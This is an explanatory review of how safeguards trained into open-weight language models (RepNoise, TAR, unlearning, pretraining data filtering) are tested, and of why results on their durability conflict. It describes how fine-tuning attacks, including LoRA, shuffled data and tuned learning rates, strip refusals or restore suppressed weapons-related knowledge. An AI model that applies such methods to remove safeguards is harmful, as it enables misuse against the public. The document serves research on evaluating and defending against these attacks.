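# Testing safeguards on open-weight AI models: why results disagree and what the tests miss

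## How safeguards on open-weight models are tested

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to a prompt. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware and modify it. Some developers and researchers have tried to build safeguards against misuse into the weights themselves, hoping they will still work after someone else retrains the model. To test a safeguard, researchers retrain the model to remove it, then measure what the resulting model will do. These tests have produced contradictory results, sometimes for the same safeguard under nominally the same attack, and much of the disagreement is due to differences in how the tests were run.

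### Why the safeguard has to sit in the weights

A company that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on its own machines, so it can filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of misuse and close the accounts of people who break the rules. It loses these controls when it releases the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a filter is external to the model, so a user with the weights can trivially disable it, and that nobody can centrally monitor copies running on other people's computers.

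A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

The safeguards that stay with an open-weight model are those trained into its weights, which users can also retrain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Many users lack the skill or motive to do so, but highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removal onerous. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards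 for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual definition, which counts a safeguard as durable if changing the weights cannot remove it, or if removal becomes significantly harder. Durability tests therefore partly measure effort, and their results mean little unless testers report how hard they tried to remove the safeguard.

### Refusing and not knowing

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, using example conversations and human ratings of answers. The knowledge needed to comply can remain in the weights, and a few steps of further training are often enough to undo this safeguard. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that training on ordinary, harmless data can also unintentionally weaken refusals, though less than a deliberate attack does.

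The other kind of safeguard tries to take the hazardous knowledge out, so that a model which has stopped refusing still has nothing useful to tell. This is unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe a typical method. It needs a forget set, text whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, text whose content it should keep. Training then minimises the sum

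L = L_forget + α · L_retain

where the first term pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice, the second penalises any change in its activations on ordinary text, and the number α sets the balance between them. On one 7-billion-parameter model the method cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while a general knowledge score slipped only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues had providers of closed models in mind. For open weights there is the further matter of whether the knowledge stays gone once somebody retrains the model.

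Much of the dispute over testing concerns two safeguards from 2024, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise is meant to keep a model from answering harmful questions. The main version of TAR is meant to keep users from getting weapons-related knowledge from a model.

### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset. The training program runs the model on a batch of examples, computes how badly it predicted their text (the loss), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Each shift is called a step, and the learning rate sets its size. A very low rate barely changes the model, while a very high rate makes the updates overshoot and can destroy abilities unrelated to the training data. Testers often state the strength of an attack in steps, but how much a given number of steps changes the model depends on the learning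 rate, the batch size and the data.

Training also depends partly on chance. The program normally shuffles the examples, and a number called the random seed determines the shuffle and any other random element. Two runs that differ only in the seed use the same examples in a different order and end with different weights. This usually matters little, but it may matter a great deal for a model that someone has deliberately made hard to train.

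Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and needs a lot of memory. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. *LoRA* (2021) reports that on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three, while matching or exceeding the results of full fine-tuning. An attacker on a small budget would probably start with LoRA, one of the cheapest tools available, so a test that omits it misses a likely attack.

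### One test from start to finish

A tester first writes down the threat model: what the attacker can do, with what resources, and what counts as success. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of safes. A TL-15 safe withstands an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

Next, the tester gets the model, usually a saved copy that the safeguard's inventors have published. In one attack run, the tester fine-tunes the model for a set number of steps on data chosen to bring the forbidden behaviour back, then saves the result. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit for such tests, divides the whole procedure into three successive stages, defend, attack and evaluate, which users can run separately.

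Evaluations measure both harmful answers and general ability, because an attack can appear to succeed while ruining the model. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if harmful answers increase and the model keeps most of its general ability. In their main results, this means a relative loss of at most 10% on a broad knowledge test. When they dropped the ability requirement and searched only for the most harmful-looking result, one model's score on that test fell from 59% to 18%. The model had stopped refusing, but there was much less reason to think its answers could help anyone do harm.

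For comparison, the tester also needs to run the same attack on a copy of the model without the safeguard. This gives four measurements, each with a harmfulness score and a usefulness score. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before the attack | 15% | 65% |
| Ordinary, after the attack | 80% | 63% |
| Safeguarded, before the attack | 10% | 60% |
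| Safeguarded, after the attack | 30% | 58% |

Comparing the two models before the attack shows that the safeguard lowers the general knowledge score by five points and slightly reduces harmful answers. The attack works, since it raises the ordinary model's rate of harmful answers from 15% to 80%. If that rate had risen only to 32%, the safeguarded model's 30% would not be evidence that the safeguard helped, because the attack would have had little effect even on a model without one.

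The safeguarded model's rise from 10% to 30% shows how much protection it lost under attack. The safeguard's benefit is the difference between the two attacked models, 30% with the safeguard and 80% without it. The safeguarded model still scored 58% on the knowledge test after the attack, which rules out the possibility that the difference arose because the attack broke the model and left it unable to answer anything, harmful or not.

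The calculation is slightly different for an unlearning safeguard, because multiple-choice scores normally range from guessing level to the ordinary model's score. Suppose the ordinary model answers 70% of the hazardous questions correctly, and the safeguarded model answers 26% before an attack and 45% after it. The attack has recovered (45 − 26) / (70 − 26), or about 43%, of what the safeguard had suppressed, although 45% might look like a low score on its own.

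### What the scores measure

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the standard test for unlearning. Li and colleagues had specialists write four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions deliberately leave out the most dangerous material and cover its precursors, components and closely related topics instead. The public version that Qi and colleagues used has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives the same total of 3,668, but a version of the WMDP paper gives 4,157.

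A program scores the test without a judge, counting as the model's answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability of coming next. Li and colleagues regard a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but a high score does not prove that the model is dangerous, because building a weapon takes more than recalling facts. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models, each tested before and after unlearning, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track scores on the private ones when answers are read this way.

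Refusal is tested differently. The tester sends the model a list of harmful requests and grades its written answers, nearly always with another language model. Four such tests appear repeatedly in this literature, and their scores are not interchangeable.

The *BeaverTails* dataset (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains question-and-answer pairs that crowdworkers labelled as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. In the larger edition, several people labelled each pair and agreed on whether it was safe 81.68% of the time, so even the human labels are somewhat inconsistent. In tests of RepNoise, a small classifier trained for the purpose scores each new answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the tester reports the average.

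HEx-PHI has 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 grades each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Qi and colleagues report the share of answers that receive a 5, so an answer graded 4 counts the same as a refusal.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model fulfils or refuses 440 requests, ten for each of 44 topics (Qi and colleagues used a version with 450 requests and 45 topics). A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model classifies each answer. An answer that gives substantial help counts as fulfilment even if it opens with an apology, and "Sure" followed by no help counts as refusal. The topics range from harassment and fraud to legal advice, which most models give freely, so a higher overall score does not necessarily mean an increase in serious harm.

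StrongREJECT was built to catch empty compliance. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote or selected 313 forbidden prompts and had a language model grade each answer on three things: whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The last two grades run from 1 to 5 and are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

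so a refusal scores 0 however eloquent it is, and so does an answer that complies in a wholly vague and unconvincing way. An answer with a 4 for specificity and a 5 for conviction gets (0.75 + 1) / 2, or about 0.88. Testers can use either a large general model with written grading instructions or a small model trained to imitate its grades.

Testers most often measure usefulness with MMLU, a benchmark introduced in 2020. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* describes its 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students gathered from freely available sources such as practice exams. A program scores MMLU much as it scores WMDP, by taking the letter the model rates most likely as its answer. This test is easy to run and repeat, but a model can pick the right letter and still be unable to write a coherent paragraph. Some testers therefore add tasks that require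 a full answer, such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; HumanEval, which asks for working code; or MT-Bench, in which a GPT-4 model grades conversations from 1 to 10.

Hossain and colleagues rely on a 560-question sample of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They justify this shortcut by noting that when tampering lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by 10% or more, it lowered scores on four other tests by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. This doesn't show how often scores on other tests fall sharply while the MMLU-Pro score holds steady.

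### Where two competent testers can part

Two people can follow this procedure in good faith, on the same published model, and still make different choices at seven points.

- The order of the data. One tester keeps the examples in a fixed order and runs the attack once. Another shuffles them and repeats the run with several seeds, and must then decide whether to report the average or the worst result.
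- The training program. Some research groups write their own, others use a widely shared library. Programs that look equivalent can differ in whether they count the model's errors on the whole text or only on the answer, or in whether the shuffling takes effect at all.
- The settings, or hyperparameters: learning rate, number of steps, batch size, and how the learning rate rises and falls over the run. A tester can copy the inventors' values or search for better ones. Hossain and colleagues make 40 tries for each pairing of model and attack in their main comparison.
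- The range of attacks. Fine-tuning is the common case, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists many other ways of altering a model, among them deleting parts of the network, merging it with another model and steering its internal states, and would have a worst-case analysis cover them all.
- The prompt format. Chat models learn to expect special markers around the user's words, and a tester may include them or not. Xie and colleagues found that leaving them out raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 and Gemma models fulfilled by 7 to 30 percentage points, while Llama-3 models stayed about the same.
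- The scorer. Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers and compared automatic scorers with the median human rating. A simple search for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1; their own grading instructions were off by 0.01. For multiple-choice tests there is a similar choice between reading the likeliest letter and reading everything the model writes.
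- The side effects that anyone looks for. A tester who checks only MMLU will miss damage to arithmetic, coding or plain conversation, and one who checks only weapons knowledge will miss a change in how readily the model helps with fraud. When Hossain and colleagues lined up the papers behind four safeguards against three common measures of harmfulness and three of usefulness, they found none of the six in all four papers, and none of the three harmfulness measures in more than one.

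## The case that durable safeguards can be built and measured

Researchers who build durable safeguards mostly accept that an attacker with enough time, skill and data will get past the safeguards. They argue that the right training can make a safeguard much harder to remove than ordinary refusals. They also argue that testers can measure how much harder if they first specify what the attacker can do. They think the added difficulty is useful even when some attackers overcome it.

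### Making misuse as costly as starting over

An attacker fine-tunes a published model because that is far cheaper than training one from scratch. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed removing this saving for harmful tasks while keeping it for legitimate ones. If that worked completely, an attacker with a harmful task would do just as well starting from random weights.

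This goal gives testers something to calculate. For an attacker with n training examples, the advantage of using the published model is

A(n) = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θᵣ, Dₙ))

Here θ is the published model's weights, θᵣ is a set of random weights, Dₙ is the attacker's n examples, f is a way of fine-tuning, and M scores the result on the harmful task. Each maximum is taken over all the ways of fine-tuning that the attacker has the resources to try. If A(n) is zero or less, starting from the published model gives the attacker no advantage over starting from random weights. Henderson and colleagues treat savings in computing power similarly, by fixing the performance the attacker wants and comparing the computation needed to reach it from each starting point.

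The training method simulates the attacker. In each round, the program fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for a few steps, measures the result, and adjusts the starting weights so that the same fine-tuning works less well. A second term in the loss preserves performance on the legitimate task.

The researchers tested this method on a very small language model, using professional biographies with gender-neutral pronouns. They wanted the model to stay good at identifying each person's profession but become hard to train to identify their gender. To attack the safeguard, they tried 50 combinations of settings and took the best result, then repeated this search six times with different seeds and data. The safeguarded model learned to identify gender about as poorly as a random network did. An older method, which removed the gender information without simulating fine-tuning, had no visible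 effect.

The test covered one narrow task, known in advance, on a tiny model, and Henderson and colleagues warned against over-confidence in the mechanism. But the safeguard did hold in a test that gave the attacker a fair chance.

### RepNoise: turning harmful representations into noise

Refusal training on larger chat models is easy to undo, perhaps because it changes so little of the network. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, links the efficiency of harmful fine-tuning to evidence that safety training relies on small, localised structures and does not deeply reorganise the model. RepNoise is designed to change much more of the network.

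Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, train the model to minimise a loss with three parts:

L = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

- ℓ_stability is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless examples, including refusals of harmful questions. Keeping it low preserves the model's normal behaviour.
- ℓ_noise measures how far the model's internal activations on harmful text are from random noise. Reducing it scrambles those activations, layer by layer.
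- ℓ_ascent is the prediction loss on harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training increases this loss and makes the model worse at producing such answers.
- α and β are numbers that set the weight of the second and third parts.

The noise term is needed because a model can become bad at writing harmful answers while its earlier layers still represent harmful text in useful detail. An attacker then only needs to reconnect those layers to the output. Rosati and colleagues describe an attack as a path through the space of possible weights, from the released model to a harmful one. The chance of completing the path within a given number of steps depends on how far the loss has to fall and on the gradients along the way. They argue that this chance is lowest when the activations carry as little information as possible about the harmful input. Their derivation leaves out several terms for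 simplicity, so the main evidence for the method is experimental.

The main experiment used six attacks, each of which fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs at one of three learning rates. A classifier then scored the model's answers to new questions on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Model | Score before attack | Range of scores after the six attacks |
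|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 0.05 | 0.47–0.74 |
| With extra refusal training | 0.05 | 0.74–0.76 |
| With the loss above, minus the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26–0.77 |
| With RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08–0.13 |

The attacks worked on the ordinary model, and extra refusal training did not help. The third row shows that making the model worse at harmful answers gives some protection against weak attacks and none against strong ones. Qi and colleagues summarise the RepNoise result by saying that the model still refuses over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but the original measurement is an average classifier score, which is not quite the same as a refusal rate.

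Rosati and colleagues also tested whether the safeguard depends on changes beyond the network's last layers. When they kept the first layers fixed during safeguard training, the protection disappeared. The weakest attack then raised the score to 0.73, compared with 0.08 when every layer could change. Keeping only the later layers fixed made little difference.

In the main experiment, the safeguard's training data included the same harmful examples that the attack later used, which is the best case for the defender. In a second test, Rosati and colleagues left five kinds of harm out of the safeguard's training and then attacked with those. RepNoise kept the score at 0.14 or below, while the ordinary model scored between 0.40 and 0.81. The safeguarded model could also still learn harmless tasks, and it did as well as the ordinary model on all five tested, which involved turning structured data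 into text. In most cases it then still resisted a harmful attack, though after one of the tasks the attack raised its score to 0.27.

Attackers can defeat the safeguard with higher learning rates and more data, and Rosati and colleagues say it should not yet count as a comprehensive defence. It is sensitive to the settings of its own training, and it needs harmful and harmless answers to the same questions, which are expensive to collect. Most seriously, it depends on the attacker's data resembling the defender's. Switching to harmful questions from a different collection, HEx-PHI, was enough to break it, and Rosati and colleagues think defenders are unlikely to have data that closely matches an attacker's. The withheld categories came from the same collection as the rest, so that test is weak evidence of how the safeguard would perform against an attacker who gathers data independently.

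### TAR: training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes TAR, a two-stage method that also simulates the attacker. The paper applies TAR to a model with 8 billion parameters, mainly to restrict knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

The first stage, random mapping, installs an ordinary unlearning safeguard. It assigns a fixed random vector to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the hazardous text, then trains the model so that its activations on that token point in that vector's direction at every layer. It also keeps training the model to predict harmless text. This stage suppresses hazardous knowledge but does not stop an attacker from recovering it.

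The second stage makes the safeguard harder to remove. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a simulated attack and fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text.
2. At points along the way, it checks the attacked model on a separate batch of hazardous text and computes a tamper-resistance loss, which is low if the attack has failed.
3. It works out which changes to the weights would reduce this loss, and applies them to the model as it was before the attack.
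4. In the same update, it applies a retain loss, which penalises damage to the model's performance on harmless text.

In the third step, the program treats the attack's change to the weights as a fixed amount added to the originals. This is a shortcut, because tracing exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 further steps would take too much memory and computation.

As a formula, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

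λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

The symbols mean the following:

- attack(θ) is the set of weights that results from a simulated attack on θ. The program draws the attack from a training set of attacks, A_train, and E is the average over those draws.
- D_TR is the hazardous text used to check the attacked model, and L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss on it.
- D_retain is the harmless text, and L_retain is the retain loss on it.
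- λ_TR and λ_retain are numbers that set how much each goal counts.

The retain loss has two components, averaged over harmless passages x:

L_retain = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_G₀(x)‖² ]

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the passage, h_θ(x) is the current model's activations on the passage, and h_G₀(x) is the activations on the same passage from the model at the end of random mapping. Penalizing the squared distance between the two sets of activations keeps the model's processing of harmless text close to what it was at that stage.

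Tamirisa and colleagues found that the choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had used the attacker's own loss and trained the model to raise it. In a large language model, the resulting safeguard made the attacker's loss rise sharply for the first few steps and then fall again. TAR instead uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its predictions. Entropy is highest when the model assigns every possible next token the same probability. This model has 128,256 possible tokens, so its maximum entropy is about 11.76. L_TR is the negative of the entropy, so minimising it trains the model to keep its predictions on hazardous text as evenly spread as possible throughout the attack. In the simulated attacks, this eventually blocked the attacker's progress at every step.

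In the first version of the paper, from August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They tested the biosecurity safeguard with 28 attacks that differed in data, learning rate, batch size, optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights) and in whether they used full fine-tuning or LoRA. Most ran for 1,000 steps and two ran for 5,000, far more than the 64 steps in training.

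The safeguarded model answered 24.0% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly before the attacks and an average of 31.3% afterwards. The model without the safeguard scored 70.5%. By the calculation in the previous section, the average attack recovered (31.3 − 24.0) / (70.5 − 24.0), or about 16%, of what the safeguard had suppressed. The average scores after the attacks were 27.6% for chemistry and 29.5% for cybersecurity. These are weaker evidence of durability than the biosecurity result, because the model without the safeguard scored below 50% on both subjects, so there was less for the safeguard to suppress.

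An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, suggests that the simulated attacks account for nearly all of the durability. The figures come from a revised version of the paper, which narrows the claim of consistent resistance to about 500 steps. With random mapping alone, biosecurity accuracy rose from 27.3% to 61.6% after attack, so attackers recovered about four fifths of the accuracy it had suppressed. With both stages, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 35.2%. With the simulated attacks alone, accuracy after attack was similarly low, at 35.5%, but it started at 47.3%. A developer therefore needs random mapping to lower the starting score and the simulated attacks to keep it low.

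Simulating longer attacks during training also seems to make safeguards more durable. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of a model with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and the versions trained with longer simulations resisted attack for longer in testing. If this trend continued, a developer with more computing power than these researchers had could build more durable safeguards.

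TAR was much less successful at making refusals durable. After five attacks, the TAR model complied with an average of 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before the attacks, it complied with 31.4%, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary model. A RepNoise model complied with 74.5% after attack and showed no sign of the protection Rosati and colleagues had measured. The RepNoise model was built on Llama 2 and the others on Llama 3, so the comparison is rough.

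Tamirisa and colleagues, like Rosati and colleagues, list several weaknesses. They studied only fine-tuning, and applying the method to larger models would take a lot of compute. Its resistance to LoRA and to some unfamiliar learning rates varied. It also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects from about 67% to 55%. They report that attacks that fail to restore hazardous knowledge usually leave the model bad at everything else too. They consider this acceptable because preserving the model's usefulness is the attacker's responsibility. But ordinary users could lose that usefulness too if their training data contains some hazardous text.

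### Why builders think durability is measurable

Rosati and colleagues make "hard to remove" testable by having the defender choose a harmfulness threshold in advance. An attack succeeds if it pushes the model past the threshold, and a safeguard works if crossing it takes more training steps than the attacker can run. They add three conditions: the model must keep its usefulness, resist training on harmful data that its developer has not seen, and remain trainable for harmless purposes.

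Tamirisa and colleagues limit their attacker in a similar way. The attacker can change the weights freely, but has limited computing power and will not spend a significant fraction of the model's original training cost. Someone with that budget could train their own model without safeguards. The claim does not cover attacks that rely only on prompts.

Within limits like these, researchers can compare safeguards by running the same attacks on each. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted Henderson and colleagues' method to the 8-billion-parameter model and found that biosecurity accuracy rose to 59.6% after attack, compared with 31.3% for TAR. They also adapted SOPHON, a safeguard designed for image models. It held accuracy after attack to 32.1%, nearly as low as TAR, but the model's general knowledge score was 27.2%, barely above guessing. Accuracy after attack alone would not have shown that the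 model had become useless to legitimate users as well as attackers.

Repeated testing can also guide improvements. One attack, which combined training on harmless and hazardous text, defeated an early version of TAR and brought biosecurity accuracy back to 58.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues then added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulated attacks. Accuracy after the full attack fell to 29.7%, and the average across all the attacks in the revised evaluation fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They propose measuring progress by the number and strength of the attacks a safeguard withstands.

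This is good evidence that developers can fix a known weakness before release. It also makes the final average harder to interpret, because Tamirisa and colleagues added some of the test attacks after they had broken earlier versions, then improved the method until it resisted them. A new kind of attack would probably do better than the average suggests.

Critics benefit when builders state their claims precisely. Qi and colleagues, who dispute how durable RepNoise and TAR are, chose these two safeguards partly because their builders clearly defined the threat models and the conditions under which the safeguards fail. Qi and colleagues could therefore rerun the tests within the builders' stated limits, which would have been impossible with a general claim of robustness.

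### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

RepNoise and TAR both try to suppress knowledge that a model already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep a model from learning about biological threats by removing related text from its pretraining data, the vast collection of documents a model learns from first. An attacker would then have to teach the model the subject, because there would be little hidden knowledge to bring back.

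Checking hundreds of millions of documents carefully would take a lot of computation, so the filter has two stages. The first looks for technical terms on a list that a language model compiled from about 24,000 papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small language model trained on examples labelled by experts classifies the remaining documents as ones to keep or remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

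O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, they skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list had flagged, which was between 8% and 10% of the total. For another, they used the full two-stage filter during the last part of training. The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats than the unfiltered one, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

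O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. They ran this attack four times on each model, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA, and averaged the results. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, and O'Brien and colleagues report that they outperformed safeguards added after pretraining by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

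The factor of ten does not come from a direct comparison with TAR. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because it was expensive and delicate to train, and other researchers had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. They compared filtering with two versions of Circuit Breaking, and compared the size of their attacks with those in earlier papers. The result is still probably the strongest evidence that a safeguard can survive serious retraining. The attack was much longer than most earlier ones and included LoRA. It is also reasonable to expect the safeguard to hold, because the model was never trained on most of the relevant material.

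Filtering cannot stop a model from using a fact that someone supplies, even if the model never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstracts. The filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. Adding Circuit Breaking made them much worse at using it, but fine-tuning the model and then supplying the abstract defeated every combination of safeguards the researchers tried. The researchers point out that an attacker who can find the right document could read it themselves, so a model that relies on such documents may not help them much.

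Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from pretraining data sometimes made models easier to manipulate with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that specialised facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on such specific information. If they are right, filtering could replace TAR for restricting weapons knowledge but could not replace RepNoise, which is meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests.

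The researchers also tried rewriting the hazardous papers to contain false information and mixing them into the training data. They expected a misinformed model to be even harder to retrain than one that simply lacked the information. They found no convincing benefit, and the false papers often raised the model's score on the biothreat questions. They suspect that even false biology text helped the model guess multiple-choice answers.

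The models in this study were small, had no training as chat assistants, and were weaker than other open models of their size. It is unknown whether the result holds for a much more capable model. O'Brien and colleagues stress that their attacks give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and that better attacks probably exist. Several large developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but when *Deep Ignorance* appeared, none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

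### What extra cost is worth

None of these researchers presents a safeguard as sufficient on its own. Henderson and colleagues describe theirs as a last layer of defence for when licences, access restrictions and export controls have failed. Those measures are also imperfect, but each makes misuse harder. Tamirisa and colleagues make a similar argument and add a legal one. American tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and a company whose safeguards anyone can remove in minutes may have trouble showing that it did. Tamirisa and colleagues also state that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance. Qi and colleagues criticise such methods but accept that they may make attacks harder in some cases.

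A safeguard's value depends on which resources it forces an attacker to use more of. Training steps are a poor measure of that value, because anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. The 10,000-step attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which an individual could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms.

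They think data is the more serious obstacle. The WMDP questions and the accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they were deliberately chosen to be fairly harmless. An attacker who needed good training material on real weapons might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts willing to help. That would stop many people who could easily run a training program. But nobody has established how good the data needs to be, so this cost is only a plausible estimate.

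This argument is stronger for filtering than for RepNoise or TAR. If a model still contains the hazardous knowledge, an attacker may need only a little data to bring it out, and possibly none on the dangerous subject itself. A filtered model has to learn the material, so somebody has to collect it. For at least one subject, that comes close to the original aim of Henderson and colleagues, because the attacker still gets a model that reads and writes well but has to supply most of the expertise.

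Two things limit the value of making safeguards harder to remove, whatever the method. An attacker can choose another model, so a safeguard does little good if an equally capable open-weight model is available without one. Also, most of the work falls on the first person to succeed, who can publish the altered weights for everyone else to download. A safeguard that stops nine attackers out of ten therefore protects much less than it would on a company's own servers, unless the one who succeeds keeps the altered weights private.

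## The case that the tests mislead, and the case for measuring the tampered model

Researchers who build durable safeguards judge a safeguard by how much harder it makes an attack. Qi and colleagues doubt that the published tests measure this correctly. Other researchers think a decision to release a model should depend on what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards.

### Average-case safety and worst-case security

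Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish two approaches to risk. Safety work has mostly dealt with accidents. Known types of accident happen at fairly stable rates, so engineers can estimate those rates from past data and try to reduce the average harm. Security work deals with people who want the system to fail. A fault that occurs by chance one time in a million may occur every time for an attacker who knows how to trigger it, so past frequencies are a poor guide.

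Qi and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, apply this distinction to open-weight models. A developer concerned with average-case safety wants to know whether ordinary users will accidentally remove a safeguard while fine-tuning the model for harmless purposes. A developer concerned with worst-case security wants to know whether anyone at all can remove it. If θ is the released weights, a is a way of changing them, and H is the harmfulness of the resulting model, the two quantities are

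average case: E[ H(a(θ)) ], over the changes that ordinary users make

worst case: max H(a(θ)), over all the changes an attacker could make

Suppose a tester tries 20 ways of fine-tuning a model. The model answers 10% of harmful requests after 19 of them and 80% after the other. The average, 13.5%, is a reasonable estimate for a user who picks a method at random and doesn't want to remove the safeguard, but an attacker can try all 20 and keep the model that answers 80%.

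Qi and colleagues treat serious misuse as a worst-case problem, because a developer who can't stop a determined attacker hasn't prevented the harm. A safeguard that fails this standard can still be useful. Qi, Huang and colleagues cite research in which a defence for image classifiers made them more resistant to ordinary image corruption, even though attackers had already bypassed the defence. Similarly, a safeguard that any expert could remove might survive a hobbyist's harmless fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues would count that as progress, provided the developer claimed nothing more.

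### Why weak tests favour the safeguard

If an attack succeeds and the model still works well, the safeguard can be removed, but a failed attack may mean either that the safeguard held or that the tester ran the attack badly. Mistakes in an attack therefore tend to make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Builders also have little reason to look for mistakes when an attack fails, because they hoped it would fail.

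Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the builders' own tests of RepNoise and TAR, such as shuffling the data or using a different training program, could turn a reported success into a failure. They also object to how Tamirisa and colleagues reported TAR's results. The main figure is an average over 28 attacks, and 20 of these fine-tune the model on the same dataset with different settings. Only two use LoRA, so although both got past the safeguard, they have little effect on the average.

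Such errors could affect policy, because governments have begun to consider using durable safeguards to manage the risks of open-weight models. In the version of their paper presented at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, Qi and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on these methods in their current state.

### Limiting the claim, as with safes

Qi and colleagues propose that developers claim only what they have tested, and use burglary ratings for safes as a comparison. The TL-15 rating is even narrower than its 15 minutes and limited set of tools suggest, because testers attack only the door and front face under ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), which defines the rating. A separate class, TL-15X6, covers the door and body, and UL (2009) lists others for attacks with torches and explosives. According to *UL Rated Safes*, a seller's guide from American Security,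 testers also study the safe's drawings and engineering specifications before they start, which a normal burglar could not do.

A safe's rating thus combines a narrow claim with a strong test of it. Qi and colleagues want the same for models. A developer who claims general durability would have to test the model against every kind of weight change an attacker might use. Otherwise, the developer would have to say which changes the claim covers and test it with adaptive attacks.

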